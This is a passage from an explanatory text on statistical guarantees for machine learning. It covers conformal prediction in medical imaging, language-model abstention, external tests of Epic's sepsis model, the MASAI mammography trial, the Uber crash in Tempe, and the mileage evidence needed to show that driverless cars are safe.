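The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration images, the coverage an engineer gets is typically between 88% and 92%. With only ten, the cut-off is the highest score, and there is an 11% chance that coverage will be below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also found a wide spread in coverage for a classifier of colon tissue calibrated on small sets of images.

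### An easy image and an ambiguous one

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so a label enters the set if the network gives it a probability of at least 15%. The network might produce these probabilities for two photographs of a fox squirrel:

| Label | Clear photograph | Squirrel half hidden by leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 96% | 45% |
| Grey fox | 2% | 25% |
| Marmot | 1% | 18% |
| All other labels together | 1% | 12% |

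The set for the clear photograph contains only "fox squirrel". The set for the other contains all three named animals, which signals doubt, so the system could pass that photograph to a person.

If no label reaches 15%, this version returns an empty set. It also tends to cover hard images too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. An alternative method, called adaptive prediction sets, adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated cut-off. It covers hard images more reliably, but its sets are larger on average.

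*Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to Eye2Gene, a system of 15 networks that predicts from retinal scans which of 63 genes caused a patient's inherited eye disease. The researchers calibrated it on 677 patients to produce sets that would contain the right gene 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90.5% of the time and had 8.1 genes on average. A list of each patient's five most probable genes contained the right one 83.9% of the time. A set of eight genes can help doctors decide which genetic tests to order and how to read the results, but it can't replace a test.

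### Referring doubtful cases to a person

The coverage guarantee doesn't make it safe to act on every set with one label and refer the rest. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example with two labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". A classifier could reach 90% coverage by returning both labels for 90% of images and a single wrong label for the other 10%. A hospital that acted only on the single labels would be wrong every time. In practice, single-label sets are usually more accurate than average because the network's confidence is informative, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

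Larger sets can be unreliable too. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested two versions of the method whose sets contained the true label for 93% of 17,778 organ images. They returned more than one label for only ten images, and those sets contained the true label 60% and 40% of the time, though ten images are too few for a precise estimate. An adaptive version returned several labels for 1,244 images, and its sets of every size contained the true label at least 94% of the time.

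Set size also reflects some kinds of doubt better than others. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, tested three conformal methods with three networks on cervical smear images that four experts had labelled. The number of labels in the set matched the number of different labels the experts had chosen for 93% of images with the best combination of method and network, and for 58% with the worst. The set contained exactly the experts' labels only about a third of the time. The researchers also tested images unlike the training data. Added noise made the sets larger for only one network, and pictures of bone marrow made them larger for only one of the other two. A hospital that referred only images with large sets for review could therefore miss images unlike the training data.

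Engineers can control the accuracy of the answers a system gives by using selective classification, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. In the procedure Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the engineer starts with a high threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, the engineer counts the errors among the calibration images with confidence above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the network is wrong on 15 of 500 such images, the limit is about 4.6% at 95% confidence. The engineer keeps the last threshold before the limit first exceeds the target.

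This search doesn't need the wider margin that the lender needed to compare 100 scorecards. The engineer can end up with a threshold that is too low only by first passing the highest threshold at which the true error rate exceeds the target. That can happen only if the limit at that one threshold is wrong, which has at most a 5% chance.

### Coverage for different groups

Coverage of 90% can hide large differences between groups. If one patient in seven at a hospital belongs to a minority group, coverage could be 95% for the majority and 60% for the minority, and still average 90%.

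Similar gaps appear in measured results. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated networks on photographs of seven skin conditions. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), one classifier with an 80% target covered 80.3% of images overall but only 58.8% of those in a rare class. Networks often give a rare true label a low probability, and common classes supply most of the scores that determine the cut-off.

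Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every individual image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews a proof that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the population, unless exactly the same inputs keep recurring. For numerical predictions, such as a fall in blood pressure, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

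The reasoning for a classifier is similar. For any image and any label, we can imagine a second population that differs from the real one only in that every image almost identical to this one has the chosen label. If such images are rare enough, the calibration data will almost certainly contain none of them, so we can't use the data to tell which population is real. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both populations must therefore include the chosen label about 90% of the time. This holds for every label, so with 1,000 labels the sets would have to contain about 900 on average, which is no better than with random scores.

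Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Average coverage of 99.5% is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

Engineers can guarantee coverage for groups they choose in advance by calibrating each group separately, with its own cut-off. To guarantee coverage for each class, they compare every candidate label's score with the cut-off for that label, since they don't know the true class of a new image. This requires more data. For 90% coverage, a class needs at least nine calibration images, because with eight the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, and the label has to go into every set. Stable results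 require far more images. Mehrtens and colleagues note that hospitals may struggle to collect enough images of rare conditions, and that any extra images might be more useful for training the classifier.

### Calibration after conditions change

The proof fails if new images come from a different population, because their scores are no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage met the target on new images from those clinics but not on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target. Coverage also missed the target when the researchers kept the original clinics but changed the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue.

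The mix of diseases matters for Eye2Gene too. Its five-gene lists contained the right gene for 90.1% of patients in Oxford but 70.4% in Tokyo, where there were only 60 patients. Pontikos and colleagues had predicted 89.6% for Oxford and 71.0% for Tokyo from the system's accuracy on each gene in London and the mix of genes at each hospital. A cut-off calibrated in London would therefore probably give less than 90% coverage in Tokyo.

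When engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight the calibration scores to match. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half the calibration scans are of infants, but only 5% of the scans in use are. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The cut-off is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. This restores the guarantee if the relationship between scans and diseases hasn't changed and the weights are right. But the uneven weights make the cut-off less stable, as if there were about 550 calibration scans instead of 1,000.

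When the data change gradually, engineers can give recent cases more weight or drop old ones. Coverage then falls below the target by at most twice the weighted average distance between the past cases' populations and the present one, where distance is measured from 0 to 1. If the average distance is 0.02, a 90% target still guarantees at least 86% coverage. Nobody knows these distances in practice, so engineers have to guess how fast to discount old cases. Angelopoulos and Bates tried this on temperature forecasts by using only a window of recent cases, and coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change.

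Other methods keep adjusting from feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes one that uses feedback on a language model's answers to update the rule for when it declines a question. After *T* questions, the error rate can exceed the target by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*T*. This is a long-run average, so a run of errors could still occur just after a sudden change.

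### Language models that decline to answer

A language model has too many possible answers to return every plausible one. One solution is to remove doubtful claims from its answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, split each answer into claims, scored how well a reference text supported each one, and deleted those below a calibrated cut-off. With a 90% target, all the remaining claims should be true in at least 90% of answers. But an empty answer counts as true, and at high targets the method often left little or nothing useful. When the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully true answers fell well below the target. Calibrating on data with enough false claims brought the share back up but left many more answers empty.

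Another solution is for the model to decline some questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of questions and its users want at most 10% of the answers they receive to be wrong. The model must decline at least 22% of questions, even if it declines only questions it would have got wrong. Some guarantees instead limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones. If a system declines half of all questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, then 20% of the answers it gives are wrong.

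Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a guarantee of this second kind on 508 questions about databases. For each question, a language model wrote 50 queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data. The system grouped the queries that returned the same result and answered from the largest group, or declined to answer if that group was too small. The researchers calibrated the minimum group size so that at most 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer. Two SQL experts judged the answers from two of the models and found wrong-answer rates of 20.0% and 17.2%.

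The calibration labels were at fault, not the mathematics. An answer counted as correct if it matched the result of a reference query on a single database, but a wrong query can return the right table by luck. A stricter check on several databases raised the measured rate of wrong answers by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points across four models, but it wasn't reliable either. The experts, who examined two models, rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the stricter check and only about 36% of those that failed it. Some of the reference queries were also wrong, which Liu and colleagues estimate affected 17.5% of the questions.

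## Two hospital tools tested in practice

Unsuitable labels can undermine a simple model as easily as they can undermine a language model. The Epic Sepsis Model uses logistic regression to warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It did much worse in independent tests than its developer reported, partly because of how the developer labelled the cases. A deep network that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) did well in a large Swedish trial, although no theory predicts its errors.

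### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, the inputs to Epic's sepsis model include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

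The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

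In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at their hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. With a threshold of 6, it produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

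The model was also a poor backup for the doctors. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Of the patients with sepsis it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time anyway.

### Inputs that revealed doctors' suspicions

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, gives two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although they sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. Singh doesn't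 think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Some of the fall in AUC therefore comes from the change in definition rather than from differences between patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined whether the model was adding to clinicians' knowledge or repeating it. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated its accuracy three times, each time stopping the clock at a different point:

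| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Someone who places such an order may already suspect sepsis. If a model uses these orders as inputs, its score can rise because the doctor is worried, and the alert then gives the doctor no new information. The model's scores from before any such order predicted sepsis no better than guessing.

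The Epic model's AUC may also have fallen because the record contains less information early in a stay. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they set an earlier cutoff for predictions. Missing information therefore probably explains much of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour may explain the rest.

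Accuracy also varied between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained less than 1% of the variation between sites.

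### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says the researchers chose a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also says they skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

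The point about the threshold is weak. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of the cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The claim that the model can help in practice has better support. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of the original model in its emergency department, where both doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, according to Epic's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. An alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, because it also reaches the pharmacist. The trial's leader says in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*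 that the pharmacists appreciated the system most.

Epic's point about tuning also has some support. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. It replaces the original logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

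The more complex model was better at every site. This doesn't show that trees are better than logistic regression for sepsis, because Epic had also responded to the criticism of its methods and all four health systems had tuned the new version.

Many of its alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't rely on another's setting. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

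The measured accuracy may also be somewhat too high. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes it less likely that alerts inflated the measured accuracy by much. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the original.

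### A randomised trial of mammogram reading

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network designed for images.

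*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the network scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after looking at the images without them.

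| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. A computer assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. The same clinics, scanners and pool of radiologists served both groups. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the new procedure, even without knowing how the network works.

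The result reflects the work of both the network and the radiologists. The network gave 7.2% of the women the highest score, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the AI group. The network flagged about 1% as at especially high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The 342 women whose images the software failed to analyse got the standard reading. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, says that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read every examination.

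### Cancers found between screenings

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening method is safe. Only women recalled by the radiologists have further tests, so a missed cancer doesn't appear in the screening results. MASAI removed the second reader for more than nine women in ten. If the network gave a dangerous tumour a low score and the only radiologist overlooked it, nobody would know until later. Detection can also rise because a method finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

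Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Some would have been missed by any reader. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers found visible signs of cancer in only 31%.

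Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report MASAI's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI-supported screening met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out a rise of 20% or more.

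Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer cases with AI-supported reading, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than standard reading and may be better. An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

The AI group also had higher sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, at 80.5% (338 of 420) compared with 73.8% (262 of 355). But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have been caught unusually early, and others may be harmless. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive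 kind most likely to be harmless. This favours early detection as the explanation, and later screening rounds should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

A radiologist can't learn from these figures which tumours the network tends to miss. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and screening found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the other. The difference could be due to a weakness of the network or to chance, and the trial was too small to distinguish between them.

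### Simple models and measured outcomes

The sepsis model performed poorly at other hospitals despite its simple form. An error bound calculated from Epic's original data would have held only if new patients came from the same population, and it would have measured errors against billing codes rather than the illness itself.

The model's form did make the causes somewhat easier to trace. Its inputs are named events such as an order for antibiotics, so researchers could suspect a particular one and check what the model did before it happened. A network that reads pixels has no named events to check. But Kamran and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's scores at different times, not by reading its weights, and that comparison would work equally well for a deep network that used the same records.

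The two tools do such different tasks that comparing their results is not a fair test of the two types of model. A mammogram may show a tumour that already exists, while a sepsis model has to predict an illness that may not have begun. It is more useful to compare the evidence for each tool. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before independent researchers had shown how well it worked, while MASAI measured what happened to patients when radiologists used the network. MetroHealth's trial also measured patient outcomes, for the sepsis model, and its results were more favourable than those of the accuracy tests. An outcome trial can justify using an opaque model for a particular job, but it doesn't explain the model's errors, so it gives little guidance when the job changes.

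### Other hospitals, scanners and versions

MASAI's confidence interval allows for chance differences between the two groups of women, not for differences between southern Sweden and other places. The trial used one make of scanner and one AI system, with 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. These radiologists already recalled few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues couldn't compare ethnic groups, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity.

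Earlier studies suggest that the results depend on how radiologists use the software. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram with AI support. Detection rose by a similar amount for women of the same age, but recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the workload did not fall. In two studies from Sweden and Hungary that used AI in other ways, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Within MASAI, detection rose by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial, possibly because the radiologists were learning to work with the system.

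*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on scanners and software updates. The researchers ran MASAI's version of the software, 1.7, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from a different make of scanner. It gave the highest score to 10.1% of them, compared with 7.2% in MASAI. The difference may be due to age rather than the scanner, because the Norwegian programme invites women aged 50 to 69, while Sweden's starts at 40. Either way, a clinic that followed MASAI's rule would send a different share of its mammograms to a second reader than MASAI did.

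Larsen and colleagues then ran a newer version, 2.1, on the same images. It gave the highest score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. The number of interval cancers with the highest score barely changed, from 90 of 200 to 89, but 23 moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it. Under MASAI's rule, the 24 women whose cancers moved down would have lost their second reader. The average results are reassuring, but they don't measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

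The trial's result therefore applies most directly to version 1.7, used with MASAI's procedure in a similar screening programme. A clinic with another scanner or version can first run the software on stored mammograms with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did, and adjust the threshold for a second reading. Wong and colleagues recommend similar local testing for the sepsis model. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK, which should show how much the benefit varies between countries.

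Hospitals can't repeat a trial like MASAI for every update, because interval cancers take two years to appear. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the final results for version 1.7.

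## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

Like the mammogram software, a driverless car relies on deep networks whose errors nobody can list in advance. Its developers learn about those errors partly by testing it on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records in detail how the software interpreted its sensor data.

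### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, travelling at about 45 mph on a test route that Uber had mapped. Street lights lit the road, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary.

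Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
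| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the software usually treated her as stationary until it had a second one. It then predicted that she would travel alongside the car, based on only a very short track and the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. It had been detecting her for more than four seconds without building up a record of her steady movement across the road.

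Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. Braking therefore had to begin at least 2.1 seconds before the impact to stop the car in time. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

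### Classification errors and design choices

The changing classes were errors of perception, the part of a driverless car that normally depends on deep networks. It would have been hard to predict that particular sequence of classes. But several ordinary design choices made the errors more dangerous, and engineers could have examined all of them beforehand:

- The software discarded an object's track when its class changed.
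- It didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
- When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried about violent reactions to false alarms. It didn't alert the operator when this second began.
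- If the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the car slowed only gradually. It didn't brake hard to make the impact less severe.
- Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking.
- Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Asking what would happen to an object whose class kept changing did not require understanding a neural network. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor risk assessment, as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

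Uber had not corrected these problems despite its experience on the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor rear-end collisions. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is evidence that Uber fixed the failure it knew about, but replaying that crash doesn't show how many unknown failures remain.

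### The rule of three

More driving can provide evidence about unknown failures, although a clean record proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials, such as miles. The probability of no failures at all is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If the failure rate *p* is 3/*n*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is about e^(−3), or 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

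The rule of three gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. If the credit scorecard had made no mistakes on its 10,000 test loans, Hoeffding's inequality would limit its true error rate to 1.2%, while the rule of three would limit it to 0.03%. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where the measured error varies most by chance.

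In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, a company needs 3/(1.09 × 10^−8) miles without a death, which is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated this minimum for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover the distance. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

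Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose a fleet really has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet's number would typically vary by √43, or between 6 and 7, so the difference of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the required distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone can't establish safety before the cars go into service.

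### Even odds of another failure-free run

Bloomfield and Rushby express the limits of testing as a prediction. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. The probability of *m* more failure-free hours is then:

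*n* / (*n* + *m*)

When *m* equals *n*, the result is one half.

The limit for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one in a billion hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

The requirement for cars may be nearly as strict as the one for aircraft. A fleet with one death per billion miles would be about ten times as safe as American drivers, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept even that. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be "a disaster", although German traffic kills about 3,200 people a year. To show that a fleet is 100 times as safe as American drivers, a company would need 27.5 billion miles without a death. At an average of 30 mph, a fleet that safe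 would have about three deaths per billion hours, which is close to the aircraft limit.

These calculations are also valid only if the i.i.d. assumption holds and someone recognises every failure correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these requirements are hard to meet even for a target as modest as one failure in a thousand uses.

### Confidence from design analysis

Aircraft engineers need far less testing because they examine the design first. Suppose this makes them 95% confident that a conventional program contains no faults, and they then test it for *n* hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, by conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours, ten times as many as from testing alone.

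The method is conservative because it assumes the least favourable failure rate in case the program does have a fault. In a simple version of the calculation, let *x* be the unknown probability that a faulty program would survive the *n* hours of testing. The probability of another 10*n* hours without failure is:

(0.95 + 0.05*x*^11) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

This is at least 96% for any value of *x*. The earlier formula gives *n*/(11*n*), or 9%, for a system with the same test record but no design evidence. Nearly all the difference comes from the design analysis, since the engineers were already 95% confident before testing.

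They can reduce the testing further by extending their claim year by year. An aircraft system may need to run for a billion hours over the life of the fleet, but perhaps only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are in use. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support a claim about that first year. Experience from each year then supports a claim about the next, when more copies are flying.

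The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Without confidence from the design, a system that has completed *n* failure-free hours has only a 1 in 32 chance of running without failure until that total has doubled five times. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts the approach when it starts from justified confidence in the design. They agree with him that early users face a higher risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable in every year.

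It is hard to see how engineers could get this initial confidence for a deep network, which has no complete specification or readable code. They also have good reason to think a perception network contains faults, because such networks misclassify some objects in almost any large test. The 95% in the example was confidence that there were no faults, and that figure would be close to zero for a perception network. The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer don't fully avoid this problem in a car, because they often need their own network to detect other road users.

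### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

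| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. The fleet has driven just under 275 million miles, which would barely be enough to show that it matches the 2013 fatality rate even if nobody had died. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Even with only three serious crashes, the reduction is between about 85% and 99% after allowing for chance variation.

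Waymo calculates the human figures from police records for the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It increases the human injury figure to allow for crashes that drivers don't report, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

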